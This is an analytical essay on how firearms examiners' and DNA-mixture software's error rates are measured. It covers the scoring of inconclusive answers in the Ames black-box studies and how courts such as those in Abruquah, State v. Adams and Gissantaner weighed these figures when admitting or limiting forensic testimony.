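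The examiners were much less consistent than one might expect from these low rates. *Repeatability and reproducibility of comparison decisions by firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2023) describes a test in which 105 examiners unknowingly received sets they had already judged, and other examiners received sets that a colleague had judged. The Maryland court opinion in *Abruquah v. State*, a murder case, includes the results. When bullets came from the same gun, examiners repeated their earlier answer 79 percent of the time, and a different examiner gave the same answer as the first 68 percent of the time. When the bullets came from different guns, these figures fell to 65 and 31 percent.

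Two people answering at random, in the proportions shown in the table, would agree about 28 percent of the time on bullets from different guns. Two examiners therefore chose the same answer barely more often than they would have by chance. Nearly all of their disagreement must have been between elimination and the grades of inconclusive, because they rarely called these bullets a match. That disagreement is still a problem for a method that is supposed to give similar results when different examiners use it.

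### From 1 percent to more than 50 percent

Anyone can calculate three false positive rates from the counts for different guns:

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Bullets | Cartridge cases |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 20 of 981 (2.0%) | 26 of 1,401 (1.9%) |
| Counted as correct | 20 of 2,842 (0.7%) | 26 of 2,835 (0.9%) |
| Counted as errors | 1,881 of 2,842 (66.2%) | 1,460 of 2,835 (51.5%) |

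PCAST excluded inconclusive answers when it analyzed the first Ames study, while the FBI's researchers included them in the total but didn't count them as errors. Collaborative Testing Services, a company that sells proficiency tests to laboratories, counted inconclusive answers as errors until about 1998. Khan and Carriquiry (2022) report in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* that it stopped partly because of high error rates in firearms tests.

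Medical researchers have the same difficulty with unclear test results. The US Food and Drug Administration tells them to keep these results and calculate the error rates twice, counting every unclear result first as positive and then as negative. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues, 2024) recommends the same for firearms. For cartridge cases, this method gives a false positive rate between 0.9 and about 51 percent. The range reflects the uncertainty that inconclusive answers leave, but it is too wide to help a judge much.

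David Faigman, a law school dean who testified for the defense in *Abruquah*, gave the highest error rates presented to a court. He put the study's overall error rate at 53 percent for bullets and 44 percent for cartridge cases, and compared this to flipping a coin. Both figures follow from the study's counts if every answer except a correct identification or elimination is an error. Examiners correctly identified or eliminated 2,037 of the 4,320 bullet sets, which leaves 2,283, or 53 percent. Of those, only 61 were false identifications or eliminations, 2,149 were inconclusive, and in the other 73 the examiner found the samples unsuitable or gave no clear answer. The same calculation for cartridge cases gives 44 percent.

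Faigman's figures are a fair measure of how often examiners fail to give a useful answer, but a coin flip is a poor comparison. Someone who flipped a coin would wrongly identify the gun in half of the sets from different guns, while these examiners did so in fewer than 1 percent. His figures also combine false positives with false negatives.

### Four ways to treat an inconclusive answer

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether an inconclusive answer counts as an error, and *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (2025) still describes the question as contested. Swofford, Lund and colleagues at NIST reviewed the main proposals in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (2024).

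Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that an inconclusive answer is an error when the marks are clear enough to support a conclusion. They suggested using a panel of experts, or the consensus among a study's participants, to determine which pairs are clear enough.

Examiners can lower their error rate without getting any better at comparing bullets. *How to make better forensic decisions* explains this with signal detection theory, which models an examiner's decision as cutoffs on a scale of similarity. She identifies the gun if the similarity is above an upper cutoff, eliminates it if the similarity is below a lower one, and answers "inconclusive" in between. If she moves the cutoffs further apart, she will make fewer errors because she is skipping more of the hard pairs. Albright and Scurich (2024), in *A call for open science in forensics*, therefore call the study's low error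 rates circular, since examiners did well on the comparisons they chose to judge.

The proposal's weakness is that a majority can be wrong. Monson and colleagues cite a palm-print study in which examiners made 45 identifications that contradicted a consensus to exclude, and the consensus was wrong in 36 of them. Checking whether an examiner is right, rather than whether she agrees with her colleagues, therefore requires ground truth. This is a good objection to using a panel, but it doesn't answer the worry about skipped pairs.

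Hal Arkes and Jonathan Koehler argued in 2021 that researchers should not score an inconclusive answer as right or wrong, because it means that the evidence is insufficient. Monson and colleagues also don't count it as an error. They add that it protects defendants, because examiners who aren't allowed to say "I don't know" will have to guess. Swofford and colleagues agree that the answer is neither right nor wrong, but they show that the usual error rates are then not enough to evaluate a method. They imagine one method that always gives an inconclusive answer and another that is always right. Neither ever makes a false identification or a false elimination, so those error rates can't distinguish the first method, which is useless, from the second.

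In a question-and-answer page for CSAFE, a federally funded center for forensic statistics, Heike Hofmann, Alicia Carriquiry and Susan VanderPlas say courts should start from the examiner's answer and ask how likely it is to have come from a same-source or a different-source pair. In the second Ames study, 20 of the 1,096 bullet identifications, or 1.8 percent, were wrong. That rate can be calculated without deciding how to score inconclusive answers.

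This is closer to what a juror wants to know, but it depends on the proportion of sets that match, which the researchers set at a third. If only one set in ten had matched, nearly 8 percent of the identifications would have been wrong. A court doesn't know this proportion for the case before it.

Max Guyll and colleagues avoid having to decide whether an inconclusive answer is an error by calculating a likelihood ratio for each possible answer. They tested 228 examiners for *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (2023) and found that definite answers were rarely wrong. Inconclusive answers were more common when the cartridge cases came from different guns, so an inconclusive answer was mild evidence that the guns differed.

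The second Ames study shows the same pattern. Examiners identified the gun about 109 times as often when the bullets came from the same gun as when they came from different ones. They gave an inconclusive answer about three times as often when the guns were different. Grade C was ten times as common for different guns, and an outright elimination was about twelve times as common, so grade C is nearly as strong as an elimination. A juror who takes "inconclusive" to mean that the test found nothing will overlook evidence that favors the defendant.

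The ratio of 109 follows the published approach, which includes inconclusive answers in the total. Leaving them out would cut the ratio to about 47 and understate the strength of an identification as evidence, because examiners in this study answered "inconclusive" more often when the guns were different. This is a good reason to keep inconclusive answers in the total, whether or not they count as correct. Cuellar and colleagues reject the ratios in Guyll's study because of flaws in its sample and analysis, and the reliability of the ratios from the Ames data also depends on the quality of the sample.

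### Performance and conformance

Swofford and colleagues propose replacing the single error rate with two kinds of information. One is method performance, which describes how well a method separates matching from non-matching pairs and how consistently different examiners apply it. They would report it in two tables, one giving the rate of every answer for each kind of pair, much like the table of answers above, and the other showing how often examiners agree.

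In one example, two methods each produce false identifications in 1 percent of non-matching pairs and false exclusions in 1 percent of matching pairs. Examiners using the first method give inconclusive answers for 10 percent of matching pairs and 40 percent of non-matching pairs, and these percentages are reversed for the second method. An inconclusive answer therefore favors the defendant under the first method and the prosecution under the second, although the two methods have the same error rates.

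Method conformance is whether an examiner followed the method's written procedure in a particular case. An inconclusive answer can't be wrong, but it can be inappropriate if the procedure called for a definite answer. An identification can also be correct but inappropriate, if the examiner made it without the features the procedure requires. Its reliability is then unknown, because the error rate describes examiners who followed the procedure.

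This is the best of the proposals because it discards no information and keeps disagreement separate from error. But it will be difficult to apply to firearms. A laboratory can check conformance only if its procedure specifies when to identify, eliminate or stop, and the profession's standard of "sufficient agreement" doesn't. Some laboratories also forbid examiners to eliminate a gun on the basis of microscopic marks alone, which was the case for 7 percent of the examiners in the second Ames study. Two examiners in different cities who see the same differences may therefore both follow their laboratories' rules, yet one may report an elimination and the other an inconclusive result.

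### Volunteers and missing answers

No scoring method can correct for examiners who never took part. Every black-box study that Khan and Carriquiry knew of relied on volunteers, who may be better than the average examiner. For the second Ames study, 256 examiners expressed interest and 173 participated.

Khan and Carriquiry checked the résumés of 60 firearms experts who had appeared in court cases. Only 38 percent were both members of the examiners' professional association and public employees, which Khan and Carriquiry understood to be conditions for joining the study by Monson and colleagues. But Monson and colleagues say that membership was not required, and 18 participants reported working in laboratories without accreditation, so the study was probably more open than Khan and Carriquiry assumed. Its participants were still volunteers, not a random sample. Monson and colleagues correctly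 reply that nobody has shown that volunteers perform better, but they had no evidence for their own assumption that any biases would cancel out.

Khan and Carriquiry estimate that participants also left about 35 percent of their assigned comparisons unanswered across all stages of the study. This would matter most if examiners skipped the comparisons they would have got wrong. Khan and Carriquiry tested this effect by simulating 173 examiners, ten of them very prone to error, with about 18 percent of the answers missing. When the simulated examiners skipped 87 percent of the pairs they would have misjudged, the observed false positive rate was 0.7 percent, the same as in the real study for bullets. With the missing answers restored, the rate was 3.6 percent.

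The real examiners seem to have behaved differently from the simulated ones. The FBI later released some of the data, and Khan and Carriquiry acknowledge that their model doesn't fit it. Each examiner had answered either all or half of what they were sent, and all the false positives came from those who answered everything. Examiners apparently dropped whole packets rather than avoiding difficult pairs. Monson and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between those who left early and those who stayed, though with so few errors the study could easily have missed a difference.

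The palm-print study provides better evidence of a problem. Examiners working outside the United States made half of its false positives, and they were somewhat more likely to leave most of their comparisons blank. If error-prone examiners complete fewer comparisons, the study will understate the average examiner's error rate. Researchers could correct for this if they published which comparisons they assigned to each examiner, but few do. According to Albright and Scurich, the FBI spent three years opposing the release of the full Ames data while prosecutors used the study's summary figures in court.

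### Tests that examiners don't recognize

The Ames examiners also knew they were in a study. They may have taken more care than usual, or answered "inconclusive" more readily because it could not count against them. Monson and colleagues think the lack of a second reviewer and the lower stakes offset any extra care. They considered a fully blind study nearly impossible to organize, partly because federal rules require participants' consent.

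Some laboratories have managed to run blind tests on a small scale by treating them as quality control. The Houston Forensic Science Center began slipping mock cases into its firearms examiners' work in December 2015. Maddisen Neuman and colleagues reported in 2022 that the examiners had reached 570 conclusions in 51 such cases by June 2021, without a false identification or elimination. The examiners answered "inconclusive" in about 40 percent of the comparisons that had a definite right answer.

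That is close to the 42 percent for cartridge cases in the second Ames study, which suggests that examiners don't choose "inconclusive" only to protect their scores in research. The result is reassuring, but it comes from a few people in one laboratory. Wim Kerkhoff and colleagues also found no errors in two studies from blind-testing programs, with 11 and 10 examiners. In the later study, they warned that a good estimate would need a much larger sample.

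### Easy pairs and too few guns

The FBI's researchers described their comparisons as challenging and suggested that examiners might make fewer errors in real cases. It later emerged that many of the non-matching pairs differed in class characteristics, the features that all guns of a given design share, which made them very easy to tell apart. Albright and Scurich report that the researchers eventually acknowledged that the study may have included such pairs. The effect on the error rate is probably modest. Even if half of the non-matching cartridge case pairs were so easy that no examiner would call them a match, the false positive rate for the rest would be 1.8 percent instead of 0.9.

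Real evidence may be harder to compare in ways the study didn't test. Bullets often deform when they hit something, and none of the 28 studies that Cuellar and colleagues reviewed reported using damaged or corroded guns. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners*, by Hicklin, Parks and colleagues, fills part of this gap. In that study, 49 examiners made 3,156 comparisons that included damaged bullets. In June 2025, NIST published a working group's advice on how laboratories should change their procedures, testing and testimony in response.

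Cuellar and colleagues' most original criticism is that the study used too few guns. Examiners made thousands of cartridge-case comparisons, but the cases came from only 37 guns, and some guns are much harder to tell apart than others. Examiners correctly eliminated the other gun in 26 to 86 percent of the non-matching sets, depending on which Beretta pistol had fired the cartridge case. Testing more examiners on the same few guns would reveal little about the guns that the study left out.

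The published 95 percent confidence interval for cartridge cases has an upper limit of 1.57 percent. Cuellar and colleagues calculate that an interval that allowed for differences among guns would reach at least 18 percent. A rough calculation shows where a figure of that size could come from. Thirty-seven guns can form only 18 pairs that have no gun in common. If each pair counts as a single trial and none produces an error, the upper limit of a two-sided 95 percent interval is:

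1 − 0.025^(1/18) = 18.5 percent

This is a worst case, because it assumes that the guns alone determine whether examiners err. The 26 false identifications of cartridge cases came from 18 of the 173 examiners, so the examiners matter too. Monson and colleagues acknowledge that their interval ignores differences among guns, but they think differences among examiners are probably larger. Cuellar and colleagues go too far if "unknown" means that the study gives no information about how often examiners err, because its results make a false positive rate near 50 percent very unlikely for examiners and guns like these. But Cuellar and colleagues are right that the true rate could be well above 1.57 percent, and researchers would need to test many more guns to rule that out.

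## How have error rates decided challenges to firearms evidence?

Error rates have rarely decided these challenges by themselves. Most American courts still let a firearms examiner testify that a particular gun fired a particular bullet. A minority have limited the wording of that testimony, and in 2025 an Oregon appeals court held that prosecutors had not shown the method to be scientifically valid. Judges on both sides relied on much the same studies, in which examiners wrongly reported a match in about 1 or 2 percent of comparisons of ammunition fired from different guns. The judges who restricted the testimony mostly doubted that this figure applied to real cases, or to the examiner in front of them, and few said that 2 percent was too high.

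### How an examiner decides that a gun fired a bullet

To find out whether a suspect's pistol fired a cartridge case from a crime scene, an examiner first compares the features common to every gun of that design, such as the caliber. If they differ, she rules the pistol out. If they agree, she test-fires the pistol and compares two of the resulting cartridge cases under a comparison microscope to see how closely their marks match. She then replaces one of them with the cartridge case from the crime scene.

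The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE), the main professional body, lets an examiner report an identification if the marks are in "sufficient agreement". In practice, she asks whether the crime-scene cartridge case agrees with her test shot about as well as the test shots agreed with each other, and whether it agrees better than the closest pair from different guns that she has ever seen. Judge Egan (2025) explained for the Oregon Court of Appeals in *State v. Adams* that this closest pair exists only in the examiner's memory, so each examiner has a personal standard. A second examiner then repeats the comparison.

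Under an alternative method, examiners count the consecutive matching lines on two bullets and declare a match only if the count exceeds a fixed number. Chief Justice Fader (2023) wrote in *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland* that its supporters consider it more objective, but AFTE's method is the leading one.

### The first limits on testimony

Judges first limited how certain an examiner could sound. In *United States v. Glynn* (2008), a federal judge in New York let an examiner say only that it was "more likely than not" that the ammunition came from the same gun. Fader also traces how Paul Grimm, a federal judge in Maryland, changed his mind. In 2010 Grimm recommended letting an examiner declare a match without saying how sure he was. In *United States v. Medley* (2018), after the PCAST report, Grimm let an examiner say only that the marks were consistent with the gun.

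In *United States v. Tibbs* (2019), Judge Todd Edelman of the D.C. Superior Court doubted the low error rates in the published studies, partly because of how researchers had scored inconclusive answers. He let the examiner say only that the recovered gun could not be excluded as the source of a cartridge case. A federal judge in Brooklyn set the same limit that year in *United States v. Shipp*. This wording avoids overstatement, but jurors who hear it do not learn how many other guns also could not be excluded.

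A federal judge in Washington was more favorable to the prosecution in *United States v. Harris* (2020). He considered the measured error rates low enough to support admission, and he required the examiner to follow the Justice Department's limits on its own experts' testimony. Under those limits, an examiner may say that a gun fired a bullet, but not that she has excluded every other gun in the world, that the method has an error rate of zero, or that her number of past cases shows how accurate she is. She also may not claim a "reasonable degree of scientific certainty" unless a judge requires it. These limits are sensible, but they don't require an examiner to tell the jury how often examiners are wrong.

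Federal appeals courts have also upheld firearms testimony since the critical reports came out. The Seventh Circuit did so in *United States v. Brown* (2020), after acknowledging PCAST's findings.

### United States v. Adams

Two courts have ruled in cases involving the same gun and defendant. After a shooting outside an Oregon nightclub in 2018, police collected .40-caliber cartridge cases at the scene. They later seized a Taurus handgun from a house where they believed Odell Tony Adams was living. Federal prosecutors charged him with possessing a gun as a convicted felon, and state prosecutors charged him over the shooting.

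In the first case, the federal *United States v. Adams* (2020), Judge Michael Mosman refused to let the government's examiner, Mr. Gover, say that the Taurus gun had fired the cartridge cases. Gover could not describe the standard he had used or say what threshold his colleague had applied when checking his work.

Mosman compared firearms examiners to the graduates of an imaginary academy for detecting forged art. The graduates use carbon dating and X-rays, publish in their own journal, and mistake genuine works for forgeries only 2 percent of the time. But each makes the final decision by listening to an inner voice. Mosman reasoned that such people may nearly always be right without doing science.

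The analogy explains why he found the method unscientific, but a buyer would still be foolish to ignore the academy's graduates if they really did that well on realistic forgeries. PCAST likewise accepted that a subjective method can be valid if researchers have measured its accuracy properly.

Judge Mosman put the false positive rate at 2.2 percent but suspected that the real rate was higher, because examiners who know they are in a study can avoid mistakes by answering "inconclusive". He counted the error rate against admission, although he also wrote that the technique has "a very low rate of error" even at its worst.

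Egan repeats Mosman's mistaken calculation that a 2.2 percent false positive rate could mean a wrongful conviction in one of every 46 cases. The observed rate in the first Ames study was 1.5 percent, and 2.2 percent is PCAST's upper confidence bound. The calculation also treats the false positive rate as the share of reported matches that are wrong, the same confusion as in *Chester*.

Mosman allowed only limited testimony about what the examiner had observed. The federal trial ended in an acquittal.

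### Abruquah v. State

In August 2012, someone shot Ivan Aguirre-Herrera five times in the Maryland house he shared with Kobina Abruquah. At Abruquah's second trial, in 2018, Scott McVeigh, the police examiner whom Grimm had restricted in *Medley*, testified without qualification that Abruquah's Taurus revolver had fired four bullets and a fragment found at the scene. The jury convicted Abruquah of murder. In June 2023, the Supreme Court of Maryland voted four to three to order a new trial.

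Chief Justice Fader called the low rate of false positives "by far the most persuasive piece of evidence" for admitting firearms testimony. He accepted that examiners in studies rarely matched a bullet to the wrong gun, but objected that nobody had shown the rate to be reliable, especially for real cases.

He pointed first to the inconclusive answers. In the second Ames study, examiners falsely identified 0.7 percent of bullets from different guns. Counting the inconclusive answers closest to an identification as errors raises the rate to 10.13 percent. Justice Gould replied in dissent that an examiner who chooses that grade has decided not to report a match, and he was right that this isn't a false identification. The higher figure is useful only as a warning of what might happen if examiners were more willing to report matches in casework than in the study, and the court had no evidence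 of whether they are.

Fader was also troubled by differences between guns. Examiners correctly identified 89.7 percent of matching bullets from Berettas but only 56.6 percent from Rugers. The court had little information about how a Taurus revolver would compare, beyond prosecution expert James Hamby's remark that its quality was "mid-level". Because these percentages count inconclusive answers as failures, they show that Rugers are harder to identify, not that examiners wrongly match them more often.

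Hamby's own testimony gave a better reason for doubt. He testified that in nearly 50 years in the field, he knew of no real case in which a second examiner had disagreed with the first, and that the second examiner knows the first one's conclusion. Yet in the Ames study, where examiners did not know each other's answers, they often disagreed. Casework is unlikely to be so much easier than the study that these disagreements disappear, so the second examiner is probably deferring to the first.

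Examiners may also mistake marks that a batch of guns shares for marks unique to one gun. In a 2007 study, Gene Rivera found "alarming similarities" between cartridge cases from two pistols that the manufacturer had shipped to the same retailer on the same day. McVeigh said that trained examiners guard against this, but no witness could cite a published standard for telling the two kinds of mark apart. McVeigh could not give the smallest number of matching marks he had ever relied on, or say whether it was as low as two.

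Fader added that an acceptable error rate depends on what the evidence proves. An error in estimating a suspect's height matters less than an error in saying that the defendant's gun fired the bullet in the victim's body. The defendant also can't easily check the result, since he would need bullets from other guns in the same production run.

The court held that McVeigh could describe his comparison and say whether the marks on the bullets were consistent with Abruquah's revolver, but could not say that the revolver had fired them.

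### The case for admission

Justice Gould's dissent in *Abruquah* gave a detailed statistical defense of the testimony. Because the jury heard an identification, he thought the majority should have considered how often identifications are right rather than how often examiners reach any conclusion. He left out inconclusive answers, as PCAST recommended, and calculated false positive rates of 1.52 percent for the first Ames study and 2.04 percent for bullets in the second. Both rates are well under PCAST's 5 percent limit.

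He also defended the closed-set studies that PCAST had set aside. Someone who matched ten bullets to ten guns by guessing would get them all right once in 3,628,800 attempts on average. In Hamby's own study, examiners correctly matched 10,447 of 10,455 bullets and misidentified none. Fader agreed that such results strongly support the idea that guns leave some distinctive marks. But the results can't provide a false positive rate for casework, where the gun that fired the bullet may not be among those examined.

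According to Gould, other examiners in the second Ames study looked again at 19 of the 20 falsely identified bullet sets without knowing the first answer. None repeated the mistake. Eighteen answers were inconclusive and one was an elimination. When the first examiner had correctly identified the gun, the second did so too in 601 of 709 sets, or 85 percent.

This is good evidence that an independent second examination would catch many false matches, but nineteen sets are too few to be sure how many. The upper confidence bound on the share it would miss is about 15 percent. The benefit also depends on the second examiner not knowing the first one's answer, and Hamby said laboratories do not work that way.

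Gould was less convincing about consistency in general. Two examiners had given the same answer for only 31 percent of bullets from different guns, and he showed that this rises to 55 percent if the three grades of inconclusive count as one answer. But people also agree more often by chance when they have fewer answers to choose from, and examiners answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 52 percent of the time.

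He also complained that the majority had left trial judges "rudderless" by not saying what error rate or level of consistency would be good enough. That criticism is fair, though the Supreme Court didn't specify an acceptable error rate in *Daubert* either. Justice Hotten argued in a separate dissent that the trial judge had heard days of testimony and made a reasonable choice, which an appeals court should respect even if it would have chosen differently.

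### State v. Adams

Oregon prosecutors tried Odell Adams after his federal acquittal and called two different examiners, Todd and Alessio. The trial judge let them testify that they had "identified" the Taurus as the gun that fired the cartridge cases. The jury convicted Adams of unlawful use of a weapon and criminal mischief, and acquitted him of attempted murder and attempted assault.

On May 29, 2025, the Oregon Court of Appeals reversed the convictions. Egan adopted much of Mosman's reasoning but treated the error rate differently. The state argued that the second Ames study, published after Mosman's ruling, was the additional study PCAST had asked for. Egan accepted the study's observed false positive rate of about 2 percent, but the court could not work out an appropriate confidence interval. PCAST's formula would give an upper bound of about 2.6 percent for cartridge cases, although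 the formula does not account for differences between examiners and between guns. The court called the error-rate factor neutral.

Egan also wrote that the second study had apparently never been published or peer reviewed, but Monson and colleagues had published its accuracy results in 2022 and its consistency results in 2023.

The main reason for the ruling was that nobody could say what standard an examiner had applied. Alessio testified that the low error rates proved all trained examiners use the same standard. Egan answered that people can often be right while using different standards, and noted that examiners in the second Ames study disagreed between 22 and 69 percent of the time, depending on the samples and on how one groups the answers. If two examiners disagree about a match, each can only say whether the marks agreed enough for her, so a juror has no way to choose between them.

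The state pointed out that Oregon courts admit an eye test for drunk driving, even though the result depends on what a police officer sees. Egan replied that the officer has written criteria for what to look for and how to interpret it, while a firearms examiner decides for herself which marks matter and how much agreement is enough.

This is a real distinction about how examiners reach their answers, but a juror mostly needs to know how often those answers are right. Egan acknowledged that many examiners match ammunition to guns more often than chance would predict. The court was concerned that jurors would give the testimony the special trust they give science. It did not decide whether an examiner could testify from experience alone if jurors would recognize that the testimony was not science.

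### Does an average error rate describe one examiner?

The Egan court called the error-rate factor neutral but returned to error rates in its conclusion. It reasoned that examiners have different error rates because each applies a personal standard, so an average is "not particularly helpful" to jurors who don't know how the examiner in their case compares with it.

In the first Ames study, 218 examiners each compared about ten pairs of cartridge cases from different guns. The average error rate was 1 percent, but hardly any examiner had a rate near that. Five examiners made 20 false matches in about 50 comparisons, or 40 percent, while the other 213 made two in about 2,130, or 0.09 percent.

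But the average is still informative. Suppose a court knows only that a witness resembles the people in the study. She has a 5 in 218 chance of belonging to the error-prone group, so the chance that she would wrongly match a given pair is:

(5/218 × 40%) + (213/218 × 0.09%) = 1.0%

That figure is again the average, which is the best estimate for an examiner about whom the court knows nothing else, just as an insurer can use an average to price a policy for a new driver. The calculation is rough because it sorts examiners by the errors they happened to make, and some of the five may have been unlucky as well as careless.

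Examiners' error rates vary widely, which is a reason to test the one who testifies. An examiner who wrongly matches 40 percent of pairs from different guns would have only a 0.6 percent chance of judging ten such pairs without a false match. A short test as hard as the Ames study would therefore identify most examiners this unreliable, but detecting one who errs 5 percent of the time would take many more comparisons.

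The Oregon prosecutors had no such test. Todd had made no errors in her competency tests or in one study, but that study was closed-set, and she kept no data on her past comparisons. The court was therefore right that the record contained little evidence of her accuracy. But it discounted the average error rate too heavily, because examiners also differ in every other method that relies on human judgment, including fingerprint comparison. PCAST's approach is better because it uses both the method's average error rate and the examiner's own results.

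### Limiting the wording or excluding the evidence

The rulings allow very different testimony:

| What the examiner may say | Case |
|---|---|
| This gun fired the bullet, without claims of certainty | *Harris* |
| The marks are consistent with this gun | *Medley*, *Abruquah* |
| This gun cannot be excluded | *Tibbs*, *Shipp* |
| Limited observations, but no match | *United States v. Adams* |
| No identification presented as science | *State v. Adams* |

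Having examiners say "consistent" instead of identifying a gun doesn't make the method more accurate, and it can make the evidence harder to interpret. In the second Ames study, examiners identified a gun about 109 times as often when it had fired the bullet as when it had not. "Consistent" could cover both identifications and the weaker answer that the marks agree somewhat but not enough for an identification. Examiners gave one of these two answers for 86 percent of bullets from the same gun and 10 percent of bullets from different guns, so they gave them only about eight times as often when the gun was the same.

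A juror who hears "consistent" can't tell which kind of result the examiner had, and may give a strong result too little weight or assume the word is a cautious way of saying "match". Jurors would learn more if the examiner could report the actual conclusion along with the measured error rates and their limits, provided the judge finds the method reliable enough to admit.

Oregon's appeals court has rejected firearms testimony even when the examiner used softer wording. In August 2025, in *State v. Ramirez*, Judge Tookey (2025) applied *State v. Adams* to a double murder case in which the trial judge had let an examiner say that bullets and cartridge cases from two shootings were "consistent with being fired from the same firearm". The appeals court held that admitting this testimony was also an error. Tookey's reasons included the method's "potential rates of error", although the court had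 called that factor neutral three months earlier.

### When the error did not matter

An appeals court can find that a judge wrongly admitted firearms testimony and still uphold the conviction if the error was harmless, meaning that it probably or certainly did not affect the verdict. Maryland requires the prosecution to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the error was harmless. Oregon courts ask whether there is "little likelihood" that the error affected the verdict.

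In *Abruquah*, the prosecution also had a jailhouse informant, a neighbor who had heard gunshots, and evidence of a dispute between the two men. Fader called this evidence strong but concluded that the error was not harmless, because only McVeigh's testimony directly linked the revolver to the killing. Hotten disagreed. Gould thought the testimony was admissible but agreed with the majority that any error in admitting it would not have been harmless.

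In *State v. Adams*, prosecutors argued that surveillance video left no doubt about who the shooter was. Egan refused to weigh the video against the firearms evidence because that was the jury's job, and could not say that the examiners' testimony was unlikely to have affected the verdict.

Tookey, however, left Michael Ramirez's convictions and consecutive life sentences in place. A jury had convicted Ramirez of killing two people on successive days in May 2019. Police never found the gun. Tookey held that the error was harmless because the examiner's testimony linked the two shootings to each other but not to Ramirez, and several witnesses said that he was the killer.

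Ramirez argued that the match made one witness more believable, because she was the only person who said she had seen him shoot both victims. The court thought this support was minimal. The support probably mattered more for the first killing, which nobody else saw, although other witnesses said that Ramirez had boasted about it.

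## How do courts judge the error rates of software?

American courts usually admit the results of forensic software if published tests show few wrong answers. They are less consistent about who should have run those tests and how closely the tests must resemble the case. The leading decisions concern programs that interpret mixed DNA samples. These programs apply the same written rules to every sample, which avoids one weakness of firearms comparison, but their owners may keep the rules secret. A federal committee has been working since 2023 on a rule for evidence that comes from artificial intelligence, but by November 2026 it seemed close to shelving the rule.

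### What a DNA program reports

PCAST preferred probabilistic genotyping software to an analyst's judgment for DNA from several people. The program doesn't report a match. It reports a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA result if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same result if an unrelated person contributed instead

In a test, researchers know whether a person's DNA is in the mixture, so they can tell whether the ratio correctly supports or opposes its presence. But they can't look up the correct size of the ratio, because it depends on the program's assumptions, such as how often a tiny amount of DNA goes undetected. A ratio of 100 for someone who did not contribute isn't necessarily a mistake, because a sound program will occasionally produce one by chance.

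Two respected programs can therefore disagree without either making the kind of error an examiner makes in misidentifying a bullet. In 2023, William Thompson described a federal case in which analysts ran STRmix and TrueAllele, the two best-known programs in the United States, on the same very small sample. Both results favored the view that the suspect had not contributed to the sample, but the ratio was only 24 with STRmix and between 1.2 million and 16.7 million with TrueAllele. A juror who heard only one result would not have known how much it depended on the choice of program.

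### Turning ratios into an error rate

Researchers get an error rate from these ratios by choosing a cutoff. They make mixtures from known people and compare them with the profiles of people who did not contribute. Any ratio above 1 in these comparisons wrongly favors inclusion. The false inclusion rate is the share of non-contributors whose ratio is above the cutoff. This rate falls as the cutoff rises, so a single figure for a program can be misleading.

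Another test checks whether the ratios are the right size. If a program's assumptions are correct, its ratios for non-contributors should average no more than 1. That average is the sum of each possible ratio times the chance that a non-contributor produces it. In each product the ratio's denominator cancels, leaving the chance that a contributor would produce that result, and those chances can't add up to more than 1. So at most one non-contributor in 100 should get a ratio of 100 or more, since a larger share would push the average above 1.

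The table applies this limit to several ratios. The last column uses the 3 ÷ n rule for studies without errors.

| Reported ratio | Largest share of non-contributors who should reach it | Independent tests needed to confirm this if none reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | about 3 million |
| 49 million | 1 in 49 million | about 147 million |

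A computer can easily generate millions of imaginary people's profiles, so the numbers in the last column are less daunting than they look. Mixtures are harder to get because someone has to prepare each one in a laboratory. Comparing a million profiles with ten mixtures gives little information about an eleventh that is older or more degraded, just as thousands of comparisons with 37 guns left other guns untested. Relatives are another difficulty, because a contributor's brother shares much of the contributor's DNA and is far more likely than a stranger to get a high ratio.

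### United States v. Gissantaner

The ratio of 49 million comes from a Michigan case. In 2015, police found a pistol in a house that Daniel Gissantaner shared, and his criminal record made it illegal for him to have one. The gun carried DNA from three people. The state police laboratory used STRmix, which attributed about 7 percent of the DNA to Gissantaner and calculated that the result was at least 49 million times more likely if he had contributed than if he had not.

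Judge Janet Neff excluded the result in 2019, after hearing from two experts she had appointed. She was concerned that the program's developers had written much of the research supporting it. She also thought the laboratory had not shown that STRmix was reliable for a sample with so little DNA from the person in question. The share attributed to Gissantaner was 7 percent, well below PCAST's 20 percent minimum.

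The Sixth Circuit reversed her in March 2021. Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that scientists had tested STRmix and described it in dozens of peer-reviewed articles, and that the FBI and many other laboratories used it. On error rates, he cited a study that compared mixtures with about 300,000 people known not to have contributed. STRmix correctly excluded about 99 percent of them, and most of the false inclusions had low ratios, far below 49 million.

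Sutton was right that the 1 percent rate greatly overstates the risk in a case with such a high ratio. But a study of that size can't confirm the ratio. Even if no non-contributor came close to 49 million in 300,000 independent comparisons, the upper bound on the chance of a non-contributor getting so high a ratio would be about 1 in 100,000. That would still be strong evidence that Gissantaner's DNA was on the gun, though the chance that a laboratory mixed up its samples may well be higher than that. The ratio also doesn't show how his DNA got there, which matters because he shared a house with the gun's possible owner.

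His answer to Neff's concern about the developers was weaker. He reasoned that peer review provides independence because other scientists check the work. But reviewers rarely rerun the program or see the tests that the authors left out. The better answer is that users have now tested STRmix on a large scale. In 2018, its developers and 31 laboratories published results for 2,825 mixtures, assembled in response to PCAST. The developers were still among the authors, but the laboratories had prepared the samples.

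Other courts have mostly agreed with the Sixth Circuit. In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), a federal trial judge in Pennsylvania admitted results from TrueAllele. An important exception was the 2016 New York murder trial of Oral Nicholas Hillary, who was later acquitted. The judge excluded a STRmix result because the local police laboratory had not validated the program on its own equipment. Laboratories differ in their equipment and procedures, so a program's error rate in one may not hold in another.

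### Access to source code

A validation study can show how often a program goes wrong without showing why. Defense lawyers therefore ask for the source code (the instructions that programmers wrote), and companies reply that the code is a trade secret.

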